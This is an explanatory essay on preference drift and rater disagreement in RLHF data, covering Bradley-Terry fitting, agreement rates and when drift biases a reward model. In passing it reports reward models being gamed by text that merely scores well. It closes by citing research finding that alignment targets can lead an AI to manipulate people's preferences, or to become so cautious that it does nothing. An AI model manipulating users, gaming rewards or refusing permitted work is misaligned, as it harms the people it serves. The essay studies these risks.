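# Preference drift and annotator disagreement in RLHF data: which matters more, and when

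## Preference labels, rater disagreement and the case for ignoring drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the kindness of a tone. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022, and it is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes current training recipes that run to many rounds and add reinforcement learning on checkable problems such as mathematics. The preference stage still shapes style and subtler qualities that people like in an answer.

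RLHF relies on the assumption that people's preferences stay the same while developers collect and use their choices, which is not literally true of anybody. A common-sense defence is that this drift hardly matters, because raters disagree with one another so often that a slow change in what they all want must be small by comparison. To judge this defence, we need to know how developers use a rater's choice to train the model.

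### From a choice to a trained model

A preference label is a rater's recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), hired labelers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

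Some interfaces let raters mark how much better one answer is than the other, for example on an eight-point scale. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers still reduce these grades to a record of which answer was preferred before training. Raters can also judge a single answer against a standard, giving an absolute verdict such as a thumbs up or four points out of five. Developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the absolute verdicts as side information.

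Labels arrive over time. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with the early weeks used partly to calibrate the raters. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches and retraining their models on everything collected so far, so labels from the first and last batches ended up in the same training set.

The developer next fits a reward model to the pile. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Call the score of an answer r. The choice probability, meaning the probability that a rater drawn at random prefers answer A to answer B, is then

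P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The choice probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 0.5 gives 62 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the choice probability.

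Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each label contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 1 point higher than B, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. If 100 raters compare the two answers and 73 choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is log(73/27), or about 1. A wider gap would add more loss on the 27 labels for B than it removed on the 73 for A. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much the raters disagree, and if all 100 had chosen A, the best-fitting gap would have been infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes this step as logistic regression on score differences and advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process of human feedback.

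In the last step the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can wander off into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

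R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model gives some answer ten times as readily as the old one did, the deduction is 2.3 times β. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model met in its own training.

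Raters take no part in this last step, and their preferences affect it only through r, which the developer fitted earlier. The developer can then collect fresh labels on the new model's answers and repeat the process. Both OpenAI teams say their procedure can be repeated this way.

### Where the procedure assumes fixed preferences

The score r(x, y) depends only on a prompt and an answer, not on who the rater is, so the fitted score blends the preferences of the people who happened to do the labeling. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large. The score also leaves out the date of the label. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) include it by writing the reward as r(x, y, t), where t is the time of the label, and point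 out that the standard methods all omit t. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that fits the language model to the labels without a separate reward model, also omits it.

A made-up example shows the effect of dropping the t. In the first half of a labeling campaign, 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, and in the second half 70 percent do. The pooled labels split 65 to 35, which gives a fitted gap of 0.62, but labels from the second half alone would give 0.85. The pooled count would be the same if 65 percent had preferred A all along. Son and colleagues describe this problem when they write that changes in preference over time show up as label noise.

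The assumption also has to hold after the reward model is fitted. A reward model fitted in spring may steer training in summer, and the resulting language model may answer questions for a year after that. In *Lecture 8*, the session of his RLHF course on preferences, Lambert says that preferences drift both during and after labeling, which he calls a problem for the habit of collecting a label once and training on it later. The assumption can also fail within a single afternoon, because a rater who works through many examples in a row may shift along the way, as Lambert observes in his book, while training treats each label as independent of the rest. The assumption is therefore not strictly true, but the case for ignoring drift depends on whether it is false enough to matter, which Lambert's remarks don't settle.

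### Jitter and creep

To state the case for ignoring drift fairly, we need to distinguish three terms, which a bathroom scale can illustrate. Someone who weighs a steady 70 kilograms steps on a scale every morning. If the scale is jittery, it shows 69.2, then 70.9, then 69.8. Its readings are too high about as often as too low, and no reading affects the next. If the scale instead has a slowly failing spring, it shows 70.0 in January, 70.5 in March and 71.0 in May, and the person wrongly concludes that they are gaining weight.

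Random disagreement in preference data is variation in the labels that favours no direction and is independent from one label to the next. It arises, for example, when a rater misreads a sentence or chooses arbitrarily between two equally good answers. Drift is a change over time in how raters judge the same answers, with many of them shifting in the same direction, as when people in general lose patience with long replies.

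Bias is the part of an estimate's error that remains when one collects more readings of the same kind. The failing scale's readings from January to May average about half a kilogram too high, and stepping on it twice a day would not bring the average down. In the made-up labeling campaign, the pooled figure of 65 percent is five points below what raters want at the end, and doubling the number of labels in both halves would leave it five points below. Bias can occur without drift, since a scale can read half a kilogram too high from the day it leaves the factory. Drift causes bias when somebody pools readings from different dates and treats them as readings of the present.

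Real raters' judgments can both vary randomly and drift gradually. Raters can also differ from one another in a stable way, with one always favouring brevity and another detail. This kind of disagreement is not random in the sense just given.

### The argument for ignoring drift

The defence is easier to examine with each step on its own line. The wording is a reconstruction and does not come from any one author.

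1. Raters agree with one another on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons.
2. Over the life of a dataset, preferences change by much less than raters differ from one another.
3. A developer can ignore an effect that is smaller than the noise.

Therefore the assumption of fixed preferences is harmless.

Papers on reward models often cite the range in premise 1. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) repeats it from three earlier papers and concludes that at least a quarter of the typical dataset is noise. The agreement rate (the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer) among the InstructGPT labelers was 72.6 percent, which is within the range.

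Premise 2 also has some evidence behind it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It found that in 2024 the stronger of two unchanged models kept winning the same share of decisive votes, even as visitors rejected both answers increasingly often. Son and colleagues would dispute the premise, since they warn that ignoring drift can lead to severe misalignment. But they created the drift in their experiments, for instance by switching the source of the labels from one reward model to another. Their results are evidence of what happens when preferences change a lot, but they provide little evidence of how much real raters' preferences change.

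Premise 3 is sensible for a single reading. If a suitcase scale's readings vary by a kilogram, there is little point in correcting one of them for a hundred grams of drift. Results from RLHF also lend the premise some support. Ouyang and colleagues trained on labels from people who disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time, yet their labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. They also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. A defender of the premise could argue that if changing the labelers lowers accuracy by less than three points, a few months of drift probably has little effect either. The comparison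 is suggestive, but all five groups worked on the same project, and a change that affected every labeler at once would not have shown up as a difference between groups.

The main objection to ignoring drift is that a shift shared by many raters remains as labels accumulate, because each new label contains the same shift. Random disagreement averages out with more labels because errors in opposite directions cancel.

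The objection is to premise 3, and it would apply even if premises 1 and 2 were both true. A rule that works for one suitcase may fail for an average over tens of thousands of readings, and a reward model is much closer to the average. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. A defender could still reply that a shared shift doesn't harm a comparison if it lowers the raters' opinion of both answers equally, because the gap between the two scores stays the same. That reply relies on premise 2 instead of on noise, and it reads premise 2 as a claim about which answer raters choose, not how satisfied they are with either one.

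## What an agreement rate of 60 to 75 percent measures

The first premise of the defence, that raters agree with one another on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, combines several different measurements. Quan supports the range with three papers published between 2019 and 2023. The papers differ in whose judgments were compared, and in one of them raters answered a different kind of question.

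### Where the range comes from

The 60 percent figure comes from an early OpenAI experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts, for instance the most cheerful way to continue a story. Two people picking at random would agree 25 percent of the time with four texts and 50 percent of the time with two, so 60 percent is much further above chance here than it would be for ordinary preference labels, which compare two texts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes this difference.

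The 60 percent describes the paper's own authors, not the people they hired. Two authors labelled a sample of 100 questions that hired labelers had already answered. They agreed with each other on 62 percent of the story continuations and 61 percent of the summaries. The labelers agreed with one another on only 38 and 46 percent. (Those two figures come from the appendix. The main text gives the same numbers as the agreement between authors and labelers, which the appendix puts at 44 and 38 percent.)

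One way to compare rates with different chance levels is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

(agreement rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

For 60 percent on four-way choices this gives 0.47. A two-way rate of 73 percent gives 0.46, so the figure at the bottom of Quan's range would be near the top if the authors had judged pairs. This conversion is rough. If one of the four texts is a clear favourite and people like the other three equally, the Bradley-Terry model gives a matching rate of about 66 percent for a randomly chosen pair. The hired labelers' rates of 38 and 46 percent convert to 59 and 64 percent by the simpler method. A lower end of about 60 percent may therefore be accurate for the labelers on that project, but only by coincidence, because the 60 percent in the paper is not their rate.

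In OpenAI's next project on summaries, which used pairs, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another on 72 percent of comparisons in the training data. On a subset where the researchers had also labeled many pairs, the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time and with the labelers 77 percent of the time. The 77 percent figure excludes pairs on which either person expressed indifference, which removes some of the closest calls and probably raises the rate.

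The last of Quan's three sources, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), measured how often one crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others, rather than with one other person. The result, 66 percent, served as a human benchmark for the paper's simulator of human raters. A majority vote is steadier than a single vote, and if every pair of answers were equally hard, 66 percent against a majority of three would correspond to about 62 percent between two individuals. The team also selected the crowdworkers with a qualification test, keeping the 16 of 34 people who agreed with the team's own choices more than 70 percent of the time.

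### Rates from other projects

The labelers behind InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement rate had passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who took no screening test and whose labels were not used for training. Members of this group agreed with one another more often, on 77.3 percent of comparisons. Screening therefore did not produce a higher agreement rate, though it may have improved the quality of the labels.

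Agreement was lower in Anthropic's first large project of this kind, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, which the team called poor. The team chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them on agreement. The pool of workers also changed during the project, so the figure is an average across different groups. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models of helpfulness and safety, crowdworkers agreed on 61.65 percent of overall judgments. Quan's own annotators, who judged mostly Chinese text, agreed on 74 percent.

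| Project | Judges | Task | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | two authors | best of four texts | about 60% (chance 25%) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | two labelers | best of four texts | 38% and 46% (chance 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labelers | better of two summaries | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers | better of two summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | two screened labelers | answers to the same prompt | 72.6% |
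| Ouyang and colleagues | two unscreened labelers | answers to the same prompt | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | a researcher and a crowdworker | better of two answers | about 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | a crowdworker and a majority of three | better of two answers | 66% |
| *Safe RLHF* | two crowdworkers | better of two answers overall | 61.65% |
| Quan | two annotators | ranking of several answers | 74% |

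*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants respect their users' choices, had 468 crowdworkers score 900 responses, with about five people scoring each. Agreement between one person and the average of the others had an alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model judge agreed more closely with the crowd's average, with an alpha of 0.58. The crowdworkers' alpha cannot go into the table because they scored responses instead of choosing between two answers.

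In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. The estimates range from 1.44 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77 percent for SHP, with HH-RLHF at 38.97 percent. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect labels, and did not compare raters with each other. Cleanlab can flag a label that most people would have chosen and leave unflagged a label on which two raters would disagree.

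### From an agreement rate to a choice probability

An agreement rate describes pairs of raters, while a reward model needs p, the choice probability for answer A. If two raters choose independently, both pick A with probability p², and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². For a single pair of answers,

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)².

If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, an agreement rate of 60 percent would mean that 72 percent of raters prefer the more popular answer, and a rate of 75 percent would mean that 85 percent do. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are score gaps of about 0.96 and 1.76. A fairly clear majority can therefore produce an agreement rate only ten points above chance, because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the majority.

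Quan infers from the range that at least a quarter of the labels are noise, but this treats the 25 percent of comparisons on which raters disagree as the share of bad labels. If raters agree 75 percent of the time and all pairs are equally difficult, only 15 percent of labels go against the majority. That share is larger if the pairs differ in difficulty, and it reaches its maximum of 25 percent when raters are unanimous on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half. At 60 percent agreement, the share is between 28 and 40 percent. None of these minority labels has to be a mistake, since a rater can sincerely prefer the less popular answer.

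Raters agree more on some pairs than on others, so very different datasets can have the same overall agreement rate. Suppose the 63 percent from Anthropic's project is the rate at which two random raters agree. It could mean that about 75 percent of raters prefer the more popular answer on every pair. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 26 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the other 74 percent, because 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63. Every label in the first dataset carries some information about what raters want, while in the second about a quarter of the labels are entirely reliable and the rest show no common preference. A developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell how noisy the label on a particular pair is, and collecting more pairs with one label each won't help. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could get through more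 comparisons.

The formula can also take a form that covers a whole dataset:

agreement rate = 1/2 + 2 × the average of (p − 1/2)².

The agreement rate measures how far choice probabilities lie from an even split on average. Because the formula squares the distance, the rate is the same whichever answer the majority prefers.

### Why raters disagree

Two raters may disagree because the answers are about equally good. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement varied widely within a single project. Their researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, and on about 80 percent of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Labelers who compared two summaries from the same model agreed 70.8 percent of the time when the model had only learned to imitate human summaries, and 60.4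 percent (with a standard error of 5.9 points) when a model of the same size had also been trained on human feedback. The drop may be partly chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if training makes a model's answers more alike, and it doesn't show that the raters had become worse at their job.

Individual raters are also inconsistent, because they get tired, misread a sentence or stop trying. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this with two states. A careful rater chooses A with the population's choice probability, and a careless rater picks at random. Suppose that 90 percent of careful raters would choose A and that a fifth of the labels are careless. Then the share of labels for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. Careful raters would produce the same share on a slightly closer pair, so we can't tell from the vote count whether the answers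 were hard to separate or the raters weren't paying attention.

Agreement among Stiennon's researchers rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from one of them overlooking something, although people in a discussion sometimes give way without changing their minds. Agreement between labelers and researchers also rose, from 72 to 77 percent, when the team replaced a single label with the most common choice of three labelers.

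Raters also disagree because they differ in stable ways, and Liu and colleagues stress that preference data therefore usually have no true label. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed on 61.65 percent of overall judgments, but on 69.00 percent of comparisons when asked which answer was more helpful and 66.53 percent when asked which was safer. Quan made a similar comparison using 200 pairs of written texts. Three annotators ranked the answers directly for half of the pairs. For the other half, they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall judgment. They agreed more often on both the separate qualities and the final judgment than on the direct rankings.

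Both results could arise because raters weigh the same qualities differently. They could also arise because each rater finds it hard to trade a more helpful answer against a safer one and decides differently from day to day. In the second case, the overall judgment is a close call for everybody, and raters don't differ in any lasting way.

The distinction matters for the defence of fixed preferences because lasting differences between raters are not random disagreement. If a developer replaces half the raters with people who always put safety first, the labels will shift in one direction even though nobody's preferences have changed.

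Repeated questions can separate lasting differences from the rest. Imagine a pair of answers on which the population splits evenly. If every rater flips a coin, two raters agree half the time, and one rater who answers twice also makes the same choice half the time. If instead half of the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, two raters still agree half the time, but every rater gives the same answer again. More generally, if a rater's two answers are independent apart from that rater's own leaning, and no leaning changes in between, then

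test-retest agreement − agreement rate = 2 × the variance of raters' own choice probabilities,

averaged over pairs. If two raters agreed on 63 percent of comparisons and each rater repeated 68 percent of their own choices on the same material, the variance would be 0.025. Individual raters' probabilities of choosing A would then typically lie about 16 points from the average rater's. (The 63 and 68 percent are for illustration and do not come from one dataset.)

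### The same raters three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their choices in a small study. Each participant compared pairs of answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries. The same language model wrote both answers, one with access to the participant's personal details and one without. The scale had five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

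The annotators preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68.0 percent). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent) when they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it only slightly better. The researchers found the slight preferences so unreliable that they tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

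In this study, people agreed with their own earlier choices about as often as raters in other projects agree with each other. If that held generally, most disagreement between raters would come from close calls and inconsistency, and comparatively little from lasting differences in taste. The study is too small and too unusual to show that it does. Treating the 75 repeats as independent gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points on either side of 68, but the repeats come from only ten people, so the actual margin is wider. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain it.

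The pairs were also atypical, because an automated judge had chosen, from 100 candidates for each participant, the 15 where personal details made the most difference to the answer. Such pairs may be easier to tell apart than ordinary ones, or harder to choose between, since a personal touch pleases people on some days and annoys them on others. And because each participant judged answers to their own queries, no second rater judged the same pairs from the same position. The study therefore has no agreement rate to subtract from its 68 percent, so the variance formula cannot be applied to it.

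Participants chose the middle option, "about the same," in 18 percent of the judgments that the researchers kept. The study counts a repeat as consistent only if the person prefers the same answer both times, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent without having switched to the other answer. If 18 percent of the repeats ended in "about the same," the 51 consistent choices would make up about 83 percent of the rest. A rater with only two options might therefore appear more consistent, or might choose at random in these cases and appear no more consistent.

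Three days is also a short gap. Some participants may have remembered their choices, which would raise the rate, and a slow change in taste would hardly have begun. Longer gaps are rare in this kind of work. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert who labelled the same Sumerian myths at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's consistency was low, and the changes were systematic rather than random. The study used a reading task with seven categories and gives no estimate for preference labels.

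### Agreement can rise while preferences drift

Suppose that for every pair of responses in a dataset, 60 percent of raters prefer A to B in the spring and 70 percent do by autumn. This is a strong case of drift, because every pair has moved by the same amount in the same direction. The agreement rate rises from 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²) to 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who tracked only the agreement rate would mistake the drift for an improvement in the labels.

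The rate rose because the drift enlarged an existing majority. If the majority had shrunk from 70 percent to 60, the rate would have fallen by the same six points. If a 70 percent majority for A had become a 70 percent majority for B, the rate would have been 58 percent before and after, even though the majority preference had reversed. And if the majority had grown from 60 to 70 percent on half of the pairs and shrunk from 70 to 60 percent on the other half, the overall rate would have stayed at 55 percent.

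Comparing a spring rater with an autumn rater does not reveal the change either. They agree with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent, which is higher than the agreement between two spring raters. Someone who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect that tastes had changed.

A published agreement rate can't be compared directly with an estimate of drift. Suppose that raters agree on 63 percent of comparisons and that the average choice probability has moved by five points. The remaining 37 percent is the chance that two raters differ on a comparison, while the five points are the change between two dates in the share who choose one answer. Subtracting one from the other or dividing one by the other is meaningless, so these figures don't show that the noise is seven times as large as the drift.

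The second premise, that preferences change less than raters differ, makes sense if it compares the change in raters' average choice probability with the spread of their individual probabilities, since both have the same units. If raters typically lie 16 percentage points from the average and the average has moved by 5, then preferences have changed by less than raters differ. To make that comparison, a developer needs repeated judgments from each rater, judgments by different people on the same pairs, and a separate measurement of the drift, none of which an agreement rate of 60 to 75 percent provides.

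## Which kinds of drift change a comparison between two answers

Raters can change in two ways, and a developer has to decide which to look for before measuring drift. Raters may expect more of every answer, as people do once they are used to better assistants. If this lowers every score by the same amount, they still prefer the same answer in a comparison. They may also come to care more about one quality, such as brevity, and this can change which answer they prefer.

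### Why a change in the general standard cancels

Suppose that raters at time t give answer y to some prompt the score

r_t(y) = q(y) + c_t + w_t f(y).

Here q(y) is the part of the answer's quality that raters judge the same way over time. The term c_t reflects the raters' general standard and falls when they become harder to please. f(y) measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, caution or agreement with the user, and w_t is the weight raters put on that feature at time t.

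In the Bradley-Terry model, the choice between A and B depends only on the gap between their scores:

r_t(A) − r_t(B) = [q(A) + c_t + w_t f(A)] − [q(B) + c_t + w_t f(B)]

= q(A) − q(B) + w_t (f(A) − f(B)).

The standard c_t cancels. The weight w_t remains, multiplied by the difference between the two answers in the feature.

For example, let q be 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and let A be 200 words longer. If raters don't care about length, the gap is 0.5 and 62 percent of them prefer A. If they all become stricter by one point, the scores fall to 1.0 and 0.5, and 62 percent still prefer A. But if they come to dislike length and subtract 0.3 points per hundred words, A loses 0.6 points more than B. The gap becomes −0.1, and 47.5 percent prefer A. If the two answers were equally long, the new dislike of length would not change the gap.

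The cancellation also means that comparisons cannot reveal a change in the standard. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that this holds even if the standard changes by a different amount for each prompt, as long as it changes equally for all answers to that prompt. If raters became much stricter about medical questions but not about poems, they would still make the same choices between two answers to the same prompt.

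Health researchers make a similar distinction when patients repeatedly rate their own quality of life. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* uses "recalibration" for a change in a patient's internal standard and "reprioritization" for a change in how much, say, pain matters relative to mobility. Patients may also change what they mean by quality of life, which would add a new feature to the score in the formula. In the 14 studies that *Response shifting* brings together, recalibration was associated with comparisons to the patient's earlier health or to sicker people, and reprioritization with goals that illness had forced patients to change. By analogy, encountering a better assistant might raise a rater's standard, while starting to use assistants at work might change which qualities the rater values.

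*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a remedy used in that field since 1979. Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed that participants also rate their earlier selves at the end, so that both ratings would use the same standard. A side-by-side comparison has the same advantage, because the rater judges both answers in one sitting.

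Greater strictness does not cancel out if it hurts one answer more than the other. Chen and colleagues point out that voters on Chatbot Arena may reject more answers because their threshold has risen, or because they read more closely and notice more flaws. If A contains five small errors and B contains one, closer reading hurts A more, as giving errors more weight would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish closer reading from a higher threshold using the votes.

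A higher standard can also change the results when raters may decline to choose. Suppose the stronger model wins 70 of 100 comparisons on easy prompts and 60 of 100 on hard prompts, or 65 percent overall. If raters now reject both answers on half of the hard prompts, and the rest split as before, the stronger model wins 100 of the remaining 150, or 67 percent, even though no rater has changed their mind about which answer is better. As Chen and colleagues note, the winning share stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out would have split like those that remain. This problem does not arise when raters must always choose.

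### Which labels contain the standard

Verdicts on a single answer, whether a thumbs up, a numerical score or a label of acceptable or unacceptable, depend on c_t, which cancels only when two answers are compared. A regression on numerical scores penalises the reward model for missing each prompt's average rating, as *Poolwise* also shows, so the fitted scores move with the raters' standard. A change in weight affects both these verdicts and comparisons.

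Since developers mostly train on comparisons, the cancellation supports the defence of treating preferences as fixed. But some reward models learn from absolute verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one trained on thumbs up and thumbs down from separate conversations. It ranked several answers to the same prompt slightly less well than a model trained on comparisons, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. Absolute verdicts can therefore teach a model to rank answers, but a change in raters' standards can distort what it learns.

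Suppose that users approve 80 percent of a model's answers in spring. By autumn they have become stricter and would approve only 70 percent of the same answers. In the meantime the developer has switched to a newer model with a warmer tone that users like just as much as the old one. The approval rate falls from 80 to 70 percent, or from 1.39 to 0.85 in log-odds. A reward model fitted to both seasons without dates could learn to penalize warmth by 0.54 log-odds. If each model had served half of the users in both seasons, the stricter standard would have lowered both models' ratings equally and created no such penalty.

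### What a shift of 0.12 in log-odds does

Comparisons have no similar protection against a change in weight, though the change can be hard to notice. If the weight on length rises by 0.12 per hundred words, the log-odds of choosing the longer answer rise by 0.12 on every pair in which one answer is a hundred words longer than the other. The longer answer's share of raters would rise from 50 to 53 percent, from 80 to about 82, or from 90 to 91, depending on where it started. The majority reverses only where the longer answer started with between 47 and 50 percent.

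The share of pairs in that window depends on the dataset. If the log-odds for the longer answer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 5 percent of pairs fall in it. A developer who collected many new labels on the old pairs would then find the same majority preference on about 95 percent of the pairs.

The shift would also barely change predictive accuracy. A reward model that fitted the old preferences perfectly would now pick the less popular answer on that 5 percent of pairs, where the new majority is at most 53 to 47. It would be about 0.14 percentage points less accurate than a model fitted to the new preferences. InstructGPT's reward models lost 2.8 points, 20 times as much, when predicting the choices of labelers outside their training groups.

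Yet the average reward for length has changed on every prompt. If raters were indifferent to length before, a hundred extra words added nothing to an answer's score, and they now add 0.12 points. Counting majorities shows only which answer is ahead, but the last stage of RLHF trains the language model to raise the score itself. The model is therefore rewarded for the extra words even on prompts where the longer answer was already well ahead or far behind.

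The experiments by Son and colleagues are a poor guide to this sort of drift. In one set, they varied the strength of the drift by flipping the preferred answer on between 50 and 100 percent of pairs. They then scored each training method by the share of test pairs on which it predicted the preferred answer. Ordinary direct preference optimization did as well as their own method, which discounts old labels, when no more than 70 percent of the pairs flipped. This result doesn't show that small drifts are harmless, because the strength of the drift and the test score are both based on reversals. A drift that changed the reward for length on every pair but flipped only 5 percent of them would look negligible by either measure.

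There is some evidence that people's weights change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. One of the study's models treats the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum of these differences, much like the formula above. In two groups totalling 196 people, participants tended to rely more over time on the features that already mattered most to them. In a third group of 153, the weights fluctuated between sessions.

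Part of that movement may be estimation error. The study adds up squared changes in the estimated importance of each feature, and this total can only grow, even if a person's real weights stay fixed. There is better evidence of change in the third group, where models fitted to one session predicted choices less accurately the later those choices came, in three of four tests. But changes in individuals need not amount to drift. If one person comes to care more about waiting time and another more about dependent children, the average weights may hardly move.

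### Changes that resemble drift

A trend in the labels can also appear when no rater has changed. New raters can cause this, as in the earlier example where people who always put safety first replace half the team. Chen and colleagues mention a similar effect in product reviews, where early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. A developer can check for this by comparing each rater's choices with that rater's earlier ones.

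New instructions can also shift the labels. If a developer tells raters in June to mark down unsupported claims, the weight on caution in the labels will jump that month, whether or not the raters care more about caution. Changing the form of the question may have a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. If the labels change suddenly on the day a new guideline or form is introduced, the guideline or form is the likely cause, since tastes usually change more slowly.

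Harder prompts lower absolute ratings, and a different mix of prompts can look like a change in how much raters value a quality such as length. If users move from small talk to programming, raters may choose longer answers more often because code needs explaining. Their preference for length on any one prompt may not have changed. The developer can check this only by comparing choices on similar prompts, or preferably identical ones, from before and after the move.

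A change in the models can look like a change in raters' preferences. Suppose the preferred answer averages 250 words in spring and 400 in autumn. Raters may have come to like longer answers, or newer models may write more, making both answers in each pair longer. To tell which, the developer should check how often the longer answer wins for a given difference in length, rather than how long the winners are. This check can still mislead if the newer models use the extra words better, so the developer should also have raters rejudge saved answers from the old models.

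The right repair depends on what caused the drift. If the instructions changed, the developer can drop or redo the labels from before the change. If the team changed, the developer can adjust how much each group of raters counts. If the raters' own preferences changed, the developer has to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later ones.

### Which date's preferences to aim for

When preferences change, whether pooled labels are biased depends on which period they are meant to estimate. Suppose the share of raters who prefer A rises by one point a month, from 50 percent at the start of a year to 62 percent at the end, and the developer collects labels at a constant rate. The pooled share is 56 percent, which is about six points too low for the final month, about six points too high for the first month, and exactly right for the middle of the year. In log-odds, A's lead is 0.24 in the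 pooled labels, about half its lead of 0.49 at the end of the year.

The target could also be users' preferences while the model is in service. If the model is used for another year and the trend continues, an average of 68 percent will prefer A during that time, so the pooled labels are 12 points too low. Even labels from the last day of collection would be six points too low. Son and colleagues aim to match preferences at the end of the data, but they acknowledge that later users will use a model fitted to past preferences.

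In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible targets for an AI system, including a person's preferences at the start, at the end and at each moment in between, and the preferences the person would have developed without the system. They find that every target either gives the system reason to influence people in ways they may not want, or makes it so cautious that in many cases it should do nothing.

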